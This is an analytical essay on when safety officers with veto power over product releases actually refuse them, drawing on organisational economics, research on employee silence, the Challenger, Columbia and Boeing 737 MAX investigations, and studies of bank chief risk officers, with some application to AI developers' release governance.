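Aghion and Tirole hold that a contract, a corporate charter or the law can give a subordinate the final say over particular decisions. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that this is impossible inside a firm because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. They conclude that formal authority exists only at the top, and that the boss can take back any decision right given to a subordinate.

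He might still let the holder's veto stand, though he could take it back, because she may resign or stop investigating if he overrules her. He would then lose what the arrangement was worth to him, which might be fewer accidents or easier dealings with regulators. Call that value *S* per period. A benefit one period away is worth *d* times as much to him as the same benefit now, where *d*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If he overrules her, he gives up *Sd* in the next period, *Sd*² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to *S* × *d*/(1 − *d*). In a simple version of the argument, he lets a refusal stand only if he would gain no more than that sum by overruling it.

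With the invented values *S* = 10 and *d* = 0.8, the limit is 40. If the boss loses 30 from delaying a minor feature and 60 from delaying the year's main model, only the refusal to release the feature will stand. The holder can therefore build up a respectable record of refusals and still be overruled on the most important release.

The limit also depends on how far ahead the boss looks. If he expects to leave soon, or thinks the company will fail unless it launches before a rival, *d* is lower. At *d* = 0.6 the limit is 15, and he overturns even the refusal that would lose him 30. At *d* = 0.9 the limit is 90, and he lets both refusals stand.

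The holder can use this argument to estimate *q* in her formula. Suppose she thinks overruling her could be worth anything from 0 to 80 to the boss, with every figure equally likely. With a limit of 40, *q* is 0.5, and she stays silent in the earlier example. If *S* were 16 instead of 10, the limit would be 64 and *q* would be 0.8, so she would refuse.

The disagreement over whether a firm can truly give a decision away matters for AI developers. Baker and colleagues' view that the firm only lends its authority fits OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group better than the Safety and Security Committee, which does not answer to the company's executives. If anyone can take back the committee's authority, it is probably the foundation's board.

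The holder's value to the firm also matters. Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik (2006) argue that authority depends partly on conditions outside the organisation. In a national survey of organisations, they found that workers' autonomy was related to separation costs, which arise when a worker and an employer part ways. By that logic, a boss should hesitate to overrule a safety officer who is hard to replace, which raises *q*. An officer who could easily find another job has a lower *k*.

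A holder might also stay silent on purpose. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for intervening only when it is justified. Such a superior accepts a subordinate's choices on small matters, even when she knows she would prefer something else, and overrules him when a project would do real damage. If a safety officer behaves like this, *q* could hold steady or even rise while she says nothing. But she needs to be patient and to deal with many teams, and the teams need some reason to believe she will eventually act.

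### Refusals that people don't carry out

Even if the boss accepts a refusal, it works only if other people comply with it. Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company for two decades, thought executives took compliance too much for granted. *Chester Barnard revisited* (Walsh and Brady, 2019) traces his views from *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) to his later letters. Barnard held that the decision whether an order has authority "lies with the person to whom it is addressed", and he was struck by "how generally orders are disobeyed" even in the best organisations.

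He argued that organisations work anyway because each person has a "zone of indifference", within which they follow orders without questioning them. Outside it, people want to know that an order fits the organisation's purpose and doesn't hurt their own interests. A refusal to release a model could fail on both counts. Engineers who joined a company to build and ship models may think that stopping one defeats the company's purpose, and they may own shares that would gain from the launch. They probably wouldn't defy the holder openly, but they might give the model to selected customers as a "preview".

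Barnard also noticed that people resist an order when it seems to conflict with the organisation's purpose as they understand it from "prior habitual practice". The executive should explain why the conflict is an illusion, because otherwise people will probably carry out the order badly or not at all. This supports a falling *q* better than the idea that executives learn something from each approval. After forty approvals, release is the habitual practice, and a refusal needs explaining however safe those launches were. Barnard was generalising from experience, though, and had no measurements of how quickly such habits form.

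He later decided that the "great weakness" of his book was its emphasis on authority. By the 1950s he believed that authority comes from accepting responsibility, and that people often have far more responsibility than any authority they could be given. In the formula, a holder who feels responsible for what the firm releases has a higher *v*, so she may refuse at a *q* where someone who sees the veto as a formality would stay silent.

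Other people's ideas about responsibility affect *a*. Aghion and Tirole describe a view, popular among legal specialists when they wrote, that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real control. An overloaded holder can more plausibly say that she couldn't have known. So a heavy workload lowers both her chance of spotting the danger and the blame she would face for staying silent.

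### Research on silence at work

Management researchers have studied similar choices among ordinary employees. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about problems on a large scale. Their paper presents a theoretical model and has no sample. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of their work, describes two beliefs that keep people quiet: that speaking up will bring repercussions and that it won't make a difference. In the formula, the first belief is a high *k* and the second is a low *q*.

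The same summary cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. It also reports interviews with working MBA students, 85% of whom had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. These appear to be the interviews that Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published in 2003. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, they spoke to 40 full-time employees in various industries, with an average of four years in their jobs. If these are the same interviews, the 85% amounts to 34 people.

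These employees' third most common reason for staying silent was the belief that speaking up would change nothing, according to a *Harvard Business Review* excerpt in NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*. So a low *q* mattered to them, but they gave two other reasons more often.

Some people stay silent without weighing up whether to speak. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about the dangers of speaking up. They interviewed employees of a large corporation and found that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then surveyed how widely people held these beliefs and, in two further studies, developed measures for five of them. The measures helped predict silence beyond what other explanations could.

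The five beliefs are that speaking up damages careers, that people need solid data or a ready solution before they say anything, that the boss will take criticism of a process personally, that nobody should go over the boss's head, and that nobody should embarrass the boss in public. People who hold these beliefs don't always feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson, who write that silence can come from "a sense of inappropriateness" instead.

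The belief that one needs solid data before objecting could be especially harmful in a veto holder. Evidence of a new kind of danger is seldom solid before a launch, so a holder who waits for proof will usually approve, and she may sincerely report that nobody pressured her.

James Detert and Linda Treviño found that leaders two to five levels above an employee, as well as the immediate boss, influence whether he or she speaks up, as Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* explains. They drew on 89 interviews in four units of a large high-tech firm, which they chose in pairs with high and low scores on a company survey about speaking up. A safety tester with a sympathetic manager may therefore still worry about a vice-president. Replacing one timid tester may change little, because colleagues matter too. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar (2010) point to evidence that beliefs shared across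 a work group shape behaviour alongside each member's own attitudes.

These findings are hard to apply to a senior officer with a veto. Most people in the studies had no power to block anything, and some of their concerns were about matters such as workflow. The studies also relied on people's own accounts of staying silent, so nobody could check whether their concerns were justified. A veto holder's job is to object, so objecting should feel less out of place. Her approval may leave a record, so she risks more blame for silence than a junior employee does. But she may have a better-paid job to lose, and a single executive may decide whether she keeps it.

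Research on people at her level is scarcer. Sardais's *Exit, voice, loyalty, and … disobedience* examines a chief executive who opposed the person or body he answered to. The study describes the options open to a top executive who disagrees, but it can't show how often such executives stay silent.

The research on ordinary employees applies more directly to the people who supply the holder with information. If a warning has to pass through three people to reach her, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it has only about a 50% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of reaching her. So even a brave holder with the chief executive's full support could approve a launch that someone four levels below her knew was dangerous.

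### Telling the reasons apart

An assessor with access to a firm's records should first establish what the holder knew, by comparing what testers had found by the date of the decision with the papers she received. If a serious finding is missing from her papers, the assessor should find out where it stopped being passed on. If she had the finding and approved anyway, she may honestly have judged the risk acceptable, so the assessor should look for notes or messages showing that she was worried.

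If she was worried, her other decisions may show whether *q* or *k* was the problem. If she stops minor features but never a major model, she probably expects the boss to overrule her when a refusal is expensive, as one would expect from Baker and colleagues' argument. If she refuses often and executives nearly always override her, she may be protecting herself from blame, since *pa* can exceed *k* even when *q* is close to zero.

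A change in her employment can also suggest why she stayed silent. If she becomes stricter once she has a secure contract, *k* was probably holding her back. The same is true if she criticises a launch only after leaving the firm, when she can no longer stop it. But she may also have learned something new since the launch or have a grievance against her old employer, so the timing alone isn't proof.

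It also helps to find out whom product managers try to win over. Aghion and Tirole suggest this for locating real authority, because people court those who have it. Managers who bring the holder their plans months ahead and ask what would satisfy her probably think she can stop them, while those who spend that time with the chief executive and send her a summary two days before launch probably don't.

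The holder's own explanation may be inaccurate. It is easier to say "I wasn't told" than "I was afraid", and a holder who assumes she needs solid data to refuse may not realise that this assumption is why she approved. Asking what she thought would happen if she refused is more useful than asking whether she felt free to refuse. Her answer is more reliable if messages from the time support it.

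## Recognising the loss of authority at NASA and Boeing

The investigations of two space shuttle accidents and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes describe in unusual detail people who had the formal power to stop something dangerous but didn't.

### Challenger: a refusal withdrawn overnight

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, past two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the decision to launch.

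NASA required each contractor to certify in writing that its parts were ready to fly. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, gave this sign-off on 9 January. After that, the launch would go ahead unless somebody objected, so by the evening before the launch Thiokol had something closer to a plain veto.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joint too slowly. At 5.45 pm they explained this by telephone to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a senior manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he didn't tell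 Aldrich.

A second call began at 8.45 pm, with charts, some handwritten, that Thiokol had just faxed. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on Thiokol's seal team, explained that sealing the joint with a cold O-ring was like shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

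The Marshall managers pushed back. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said such a rule might force NASA to wait until April.

At about 10.30 pm Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on arguing against the launch until they decided that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching,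 and nobody spoke when Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed.

Nobody overrode Thiokol's refusal. Hardy had told everyone on the call that he would respect it, so *q*, the chance that a refusal stands, was high. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". If so, the explanation is *k*, the personal or commercial harm from refusing. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him.

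Lund gave a different reason. Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the switch until days later. It mattered because the evidence was too thin for either side to prove its case, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. The engineers couldn't show that the seals would fail, since damaged seals had held before, and nobody could have shown that they would hold in such cold. Under the usual rule, Challenger would not have launched on the same evidence.

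Better use of the data might have helped. The managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. NASA had also raised the pressure of a leak test on these joints in early 1984, which probably caused some of the damage. But six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, and if temperature had made no difference, the chance that those six would include the four coldest flights was only about 1 in 90. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C).

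The people with the final say never heard about the argument. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about bad weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was still arguing for a delay, and the NASA managers told him it was not his concern. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known. The Rogers Commission noted, in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference between NASA and Thiokol.

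### How damage to the seals became normal

Thiokol objected only after it and NASA had spent years accepting more and more damage to the O-rings. Under the original design, no hot gas was supposed to reach them. The history below comes from the Rogers Commission.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches on the shuttle's second flight. | They left it out of the top-level review for the next flight. |
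| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed. | They reclassified the joint as one whose failure could kill the crew, then waived the requirement for a backup in March 1983. |
| February 1984 | Two joints had eroded rings. | They accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a test. |
| January 1985 | On the coldest flight so far, gas got past a main ring and heated its backup. | Thiokol's answer was "accept risk". An 18-page analysis shrank to one chart for top management, with no mention of temperature. |
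| April 1985 | A main ring in another joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070. | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row. |

The launch constraint is the clearest example of a power that weakened while its wording stayed the same. Under Marshall's written definition from 1980, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy both imposed this constraint and waived it. He told the Commission that it required him to present the latest data at the next review and show that the earlier reasoning still held. He was treating a rule for stopping flights as a topic to cover at a review. Aldrich and his superiors in Washington apparently didn't know that the constraint existed.

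Then even the agenda item disappeared. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo asking to close this one, though his team was still looking for a solution. When asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it meant Challenger flew without even a recorded waiver.

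The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the "normalisation of deviance". People see something the design doesn't allow for, study it, find a reason to think it tolerable and fly again. The successful flight then becomes part of the evidence for tolerating the next, slightly worse case. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, had similarly compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette".

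The Commission said the managers waived constraints at the expense of safety and kept serious problems inside Marshall instead of reporting them. Vaughan argued that they mostly followed NASA's procedures, under which waivers were routine, and sincerely believed the joint was an acceptable risk. She thought schedule pressure affected them mainly by shaping what everyone regarded as normal.

Some of the Commission's evidence supports her. McDonald, who argued hard against the launch, had himself written to NASA seven weeks earlier asking it to close the O-ring problem. Boisjoly testified that some test results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in ordinary conditions. But he had also warned Lund in July 1985 that a failure could mean "loss of human life", so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. And Marshall did not tell Houston about launch constraints, although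 NASA's rules required it to.

The disagreement affects what a designer should do. If the Commission is right, more candid managers and stricter reporting might have been enough. If Vaughan is right, other equally conscientious managers would probably have approved the same flights, so someone who took no part in the earlier decisions needs to re-examine the accepted risks from the beginning.

### Columbia: a safety staff paid by the programme it checked

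The Rogers Commission found that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The commission recommended a safety office independent of the shuttle programme, with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created a new headquarters office in 1986, but the safety staff at its centres still depended on other programmes for money.

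On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation contributed to the accident as much as the foam did.

NASA officials first told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. Shuttle managers bought safety services from the centres, so the programme's budget determined how much checking it received, and the safety experts depended on the people they were checking for their livelihoods. The shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the programme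 and headquarters on shuttle safety, and he had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

A government audit criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA never changed it. In 2002 a task force reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to a launch, with NASA and the main contractor holding the other two. The board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down launch preparations.

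NASA had also let waivers accumulate. Of the 4,222 components it listed whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Managers had also grown used to foam strikes, as they had to O-ring erosion, and over 22 years came to treat them as a maintenance issue. When foam from the fuel tank hit a booster in October 2002, they cleared the next flight by restating old arguments. After foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia, the chair of its mission management team looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

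Engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing while Columbia was in orbit. Shuttle managers refused, but still demanded that the engineers prove the damage was dangerous. The board called this an inverted burden of proof. It was harsher than the one Thiokol had faced, because the managers had also denied the engineers the images they needed to meet it.

The engineers had to rely on a computer model instead. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, which the engineers mentioned only at the bottom of their key slide. They briefed a lower-level group for 40 minutes, but the mission management team discussed the issue for only three. People in those meetings felt pressure to stay quiet about matters outside their own speciality, and the chair hurried towards the conclusion that there was no danger to the flight. Worried engineers emailed one another,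 but their emails never reached the management team. According to the board, safety staff were present in the process but said almost nothing.

The board recommended an independent technical authority to set technical requirements and decide on every waiver. The programme manager would keep control of cost and schedule but could no longer excuse the programme from a safety rule. The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organisational cause of the accident as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

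The model for this came partly from the US Navy, where the people who own the safety requirements for submarines and their reactors have separate funding from the people who run the programmes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks Air Force rockets before launch and has no schedule or cost targets. Rockets in that programme failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The checks may explain part of the gap, but the two groups may also have differed in many other ways.

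Columbia fits Vaughan's account well, since different managers repeated the pattern 17 years later with a different part of the shuttle. But it is not a clean test, because NASA had never fully adopted the independence the Rogers Commission asked for. The reforms after Columbia did not make every objection binding, and in 2006 NASA launched a shuttle despite two recorded objections.

### Boeing: approvals by the manufacturer's own staff

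The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner itself. The law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who decide on the agency's behalf whether a part meets the rules.

The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, and they dealt directly with the agency. In 2009 Boeing moved to a system called Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing selected the engineers and they reported to its managers. The FAA could still refuse to certify an aircraft, but it now depended more on Boeing for the information it would need to do so.

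Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published an investigation that described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

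The committee also obtained an internal survey Boeing carried out in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Among the delegated employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The second figure is more troubling for anyone relying on their sign-off, because it suggests that many of them saw a high *k* even in complaining, let alone refusing. The survey doesn't show how many gave way, and it can't show that delegation made the pressure worse, because there is no comparable survey from before 2009.

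Pressure also affected the regulator. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. In a survey of FAA safety staff released in 2020, many said senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in February 2021 that the FAA's engineers had not fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing presented it as a modification of an existing system. He also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give its delegated employees enough independence. That year the FAA interviewed a small sample of them, and about a third described pressure or difficulty being open with the agency.

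Congress had already changed the law in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the delegated employees individually, and their managers face penalties for interfering with their work. Boeing also reorganised the unit. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered reported that the new structure was better but still left room for managers to retaliate against these employees, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings.

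The problem had not gone away. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards. Unlike with MCAS, the delegated employee had at least made the finding, and the regulator learned of the pressure. The FAA had renewed Boeing's delegation for three years in June 2025, and later that September it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

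### Warning signs

These cases came to light because people died, so we can't tell from them how often the same signs appear in organisations that never have an accident. A single sign is a reason to look further, while several together, especially around the same product, are good reason to doubt that anyone would refuse or that a refusal would stand. An assessor can look for most of these signs in ordinary records.

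- Late or shortened information. Compare the date on which a tester first recorded a problem with the date on which the veto holder heard of it, and then compare the two versions. Temperature vanished between an 18-page analysis and a one-page chart.
- A reversed burden of proof. Look at the questions people put to the objector. "Can you prove it will fail?" is a bad sign when the written rule asks the product team to show that a release is safe. It is worse if managers have also refused a test that could settle the matter.
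- Exceptions that become precedents. Count the waivers, note who granted them and check when someone last reviewed each one. If the case for a new waiver rests mainly on the last one having turned out well, the rule has probably stopped restraining anybody.
- Objections renamed as accepted risks. Trace each old objection to its present entry in the records. It may now be an "accepted risk", a "maintenance issue" or simply "closed". Someone should be able to point to the repair or the new evidence that justified the change.
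- Dependence for budget and career. Find out who pays for the holder's staff and tests, who sets the holder's salary and who decides on the next promotion. If the answer is the manager whose product the holder reviews, ask what happened to the last person who refused.

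## Deciding how much power a safety officer needs, from the evidence on banks

Banks allow a wider comparison than the NASA and Boeing investigations do. Dozens of large banks have had the same kind of safety officer for decades, some did much better than others in the 2008 financial crisis, and their share prices are available for good days as well as bad ones.

### What a chief risk officer does

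A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) oversees the bank's risks, from bad loans to fraud and cyberattacks. Eric Holmquist, a consultant who has done the job, told Banking Dive that a CRO mainly builds the bank's system for managing risk and challenges business leaders when they decide how much risk to take. Traders and lenders remain responsible for the risks they take, the CRO's staff check them, and internal auditors check both groups. Bankers call this arrangement the "three lines of defence".

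The title of chief risk officer (CRO) spread among banks before the job carried much power. According to American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence*, the title often meant little in the 1990s and usually went to the chief credit officer, regardless of what he or she knew about other kinds of risk. Of the large American banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), 40% had a CRO or an equivalent in 1994, and all did by 2008.

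Risk.net's *Reporting for duty* describes how losses in the credit crisis then prompted new appointments at Morgan Stanley, HSBC and Merrill Lynch, among others. Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011) reports that Bank of America's CRO, Bruce Thompson, received $11.4 million for 2010, more than any other executive there, and became chief financial officer the next year. Such a promotion is a sign of status, but a CRO who hopes for one has more to lose by annoying the people who could grant it.

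American rules now require banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer (CRO). Silicon Valley Bank had none for much of 2022, and it collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The danger was familiar, so a good CRO might well have foreseen it, but we can't tell from one bank whether the executives would have listened.

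### Veto or influence

Bankers disagree about whether a CRO should be able to block a deal. Holmquist told Banking Dive that the industry once saw the job as carrying a veto but has reconsidered, and that a CRO "should lead by influence, not by authority". He said he had built enough credibility at Customers Bank that management would agree when he said a proposal didn't fit the bank's strategy or risk appetite.

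One argument for influence is that no rulebook covers every risk, so a bank needs managers who make sensible decisions before anything reaches the CRO. A manager who expects the CRO to catch mistakes may stop looking for them. People also tell an overseer less when she can use what they say to stop them, a problem Aghion and Tirole identified. *The ever-expanding role of chief risk officer* (Hintze, 2025) reports McKinsey's finding that CROs spend up to 56% of their time with executives and the board. They would probably learn less in those meetings if everyone saw them as an obstacle.

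The case for a veto is that a CRO without one has to persuade the people they are trying to restrain. Gale Simons-Poole, the CRO of the lender BHG Financial, told Banking Dive about disagreeing with other executives: "Are you always going to win? No." She thought the disagreement still made everyone think more broadly. That attitude is reasonable when the dispute is over a badly priced loan, but not when losing one argument could destroy the bank.

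A bank can rely on its chief risk officer's influence for ordinary decisions and keep a veto in reserve. After the 2008 crisis, some banks moved towards formal powers. In an Economist Intelligence Unit survey of 180 financial professionals, the share who said their chief risk officer could act alone to curtail a transaction had risen by 9% since the crisis began, and the share who said this of their chief compliance officer had risen by 11%, according to Risk.net's *Chief risk and compliance officers increasingly vetting business activities*.

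Risk.net's later benchmarking of banks, reported in its *Enterprise Risk* pages, found that formal vetoes were concentrated among the largest lenders, which used them only as a last resort. The finding covers enterprise risk teams, the staff who look at risk across a whole bank, and not CROs in general. Large lenders may need vetoes because a risk officer can't know every manager personally, or they may have them because supervisors watch large lenders more closely. The rare use doesn't show whether these vetoes still have force.

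Risk.net's 2026 survey of 52 banks also shows where risk staff have the least influence. About 72% of respondents said their bank had fully built its risk appetite, the amount of risk the board will accept, into business planning and investment choices. Only 50% said so for launches of new products and services, which are the closest thing in banking to releasing an AI model.

Four in five banks told Risk.net that they had exceeded their risk appetite in the past year. The banks that reported no breaches had slimmer frameworks, so some may have avoided breaches by setting fewer limits. A clear written mandate doesn't guarantee much either. Teneo's *UK Financial Services Chief Risk Officer Survey 2026* (2026) found that 85% of CROs said roles and responsibilities for risk were clearly defined, but it still found persistent weaknesses in how firms applied the three lines of defence day to day.

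### Banks that gave the job more standing

None of this shows whether a stronger CRO makes a bank safer. Ellul and Yerramilli tested that with data on 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they built an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was, from six facts:

- whether the bank had a CRO or an equivalent
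- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined these facts using a statistical method that chooses the weights from the data, so they did not have to decide which fact mattered most. Banks had a CRO in 81% of the yearly observations, but the CRO was prominent enough to be among the five best-paid executives in only 21%.

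Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. In a comparison across banks, an index one standard deviation higher, which is a fairly typical difference, went with 5.4% lower tail risk the next year. That would reduce the average loss to about 4.4%. Comparing each bank with itself over time gave a difference of 13.2%, which would reduce the loss to about 4.1%.

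Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was 10.6% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. The link between higher scores and smaller holdings of the privately issued mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis disappeared after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer, in which case the promotion would not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that lost heavily in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade than other banks, and did not strengthen it any faster. The banks that lost heavily seem to have had a settled way of doing business that those losses didn't change.

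Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any such fixed culture, and the link with lower risk remained. But a bank's attitude to risk can change, and a frightened board might cut risks and promote its CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true. Their further tests suggest that changes in attitude can't account for the whole link, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

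### Banks that had to create the job

A law that forces banks to appoint a CRO avoids part of this problem, because the banks don't choose when to do it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) studied the effects in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

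They compared the change in risk at banks that had to create the position with the change at banks that already had it. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Forcing 14 banks to set up a risk committee made no significant difference to their risk compared with the 38 that already had one. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, and again found no significant effect.

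More strangely, risk at the banks that had to appoint a CRO rose by 23% of the typical level, relative to banks that already had one. But only four banks had to appoint a CRO, against 19 that already had one, and the method can show a rise even when risk falls at every bank, if it falls less at those that had to appoint one. To use invented figures, suppose daily volatility fell from 3.2% to 1.8% at banks that already had a CRO, and from 2.6% to 1.6% at those that had to appoint one. The drops are 1.4 and 1.0 percentage points, so the estimated effect of appointing a CRO is an increase of 0.4 points.

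Something like that probably happened, because banks that already had a CRO had seen their risk rise more during the crisis, so it had further to fall. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect of the CRO was no longer significant. They couldn't check the effect by comparing banks on either side of the $50 billion threshold, because only three suitable banks were close enough to it.

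*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a follow-up in which the same researchers extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the tests for risk committees and chief risk officers. Adding either one was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the other 83%.

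This is fairly good evidence that ordering a bank to form a risk committee does little by itself. It is much weaker evidence about CROs, because four banks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also suggest that some banks may have appointed a CRO without giving them any power, so the study may not show what a CRO with power would achieve.

### How a risk officer could add to the risk

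In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin argue that appointing a chief risk officer (CRO) can make a bank more dangerous. They examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or the chance that a borrower defaults. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps, but no more likely to use safer, long-established ones such as futures.

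They offer two explanations. The first is about what the risk managers wanted. Risk managers had lost influence in the 1990s boom, when few people feared a catastrophe, and they won it back by promising to increase profits. They aimed for the highest return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives looked like a good way to get it. When regulators tightened the rules in the early 2000s, chief executives promoted risk managers to show that they took risk seriously. In a talk described in UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), Dobbin had contrasted risk managers with other compliance professionals, who tend to exaggerate the danger of government sanctions.

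The other explanation is what psychologists call "moral licensing", the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something questionable afterwards. Pernell and her colleagues apply the idea to organisations. Once a bank has a senior officer for risk, they argue, other managers feel that someone is dealing with risk and police themselves less.

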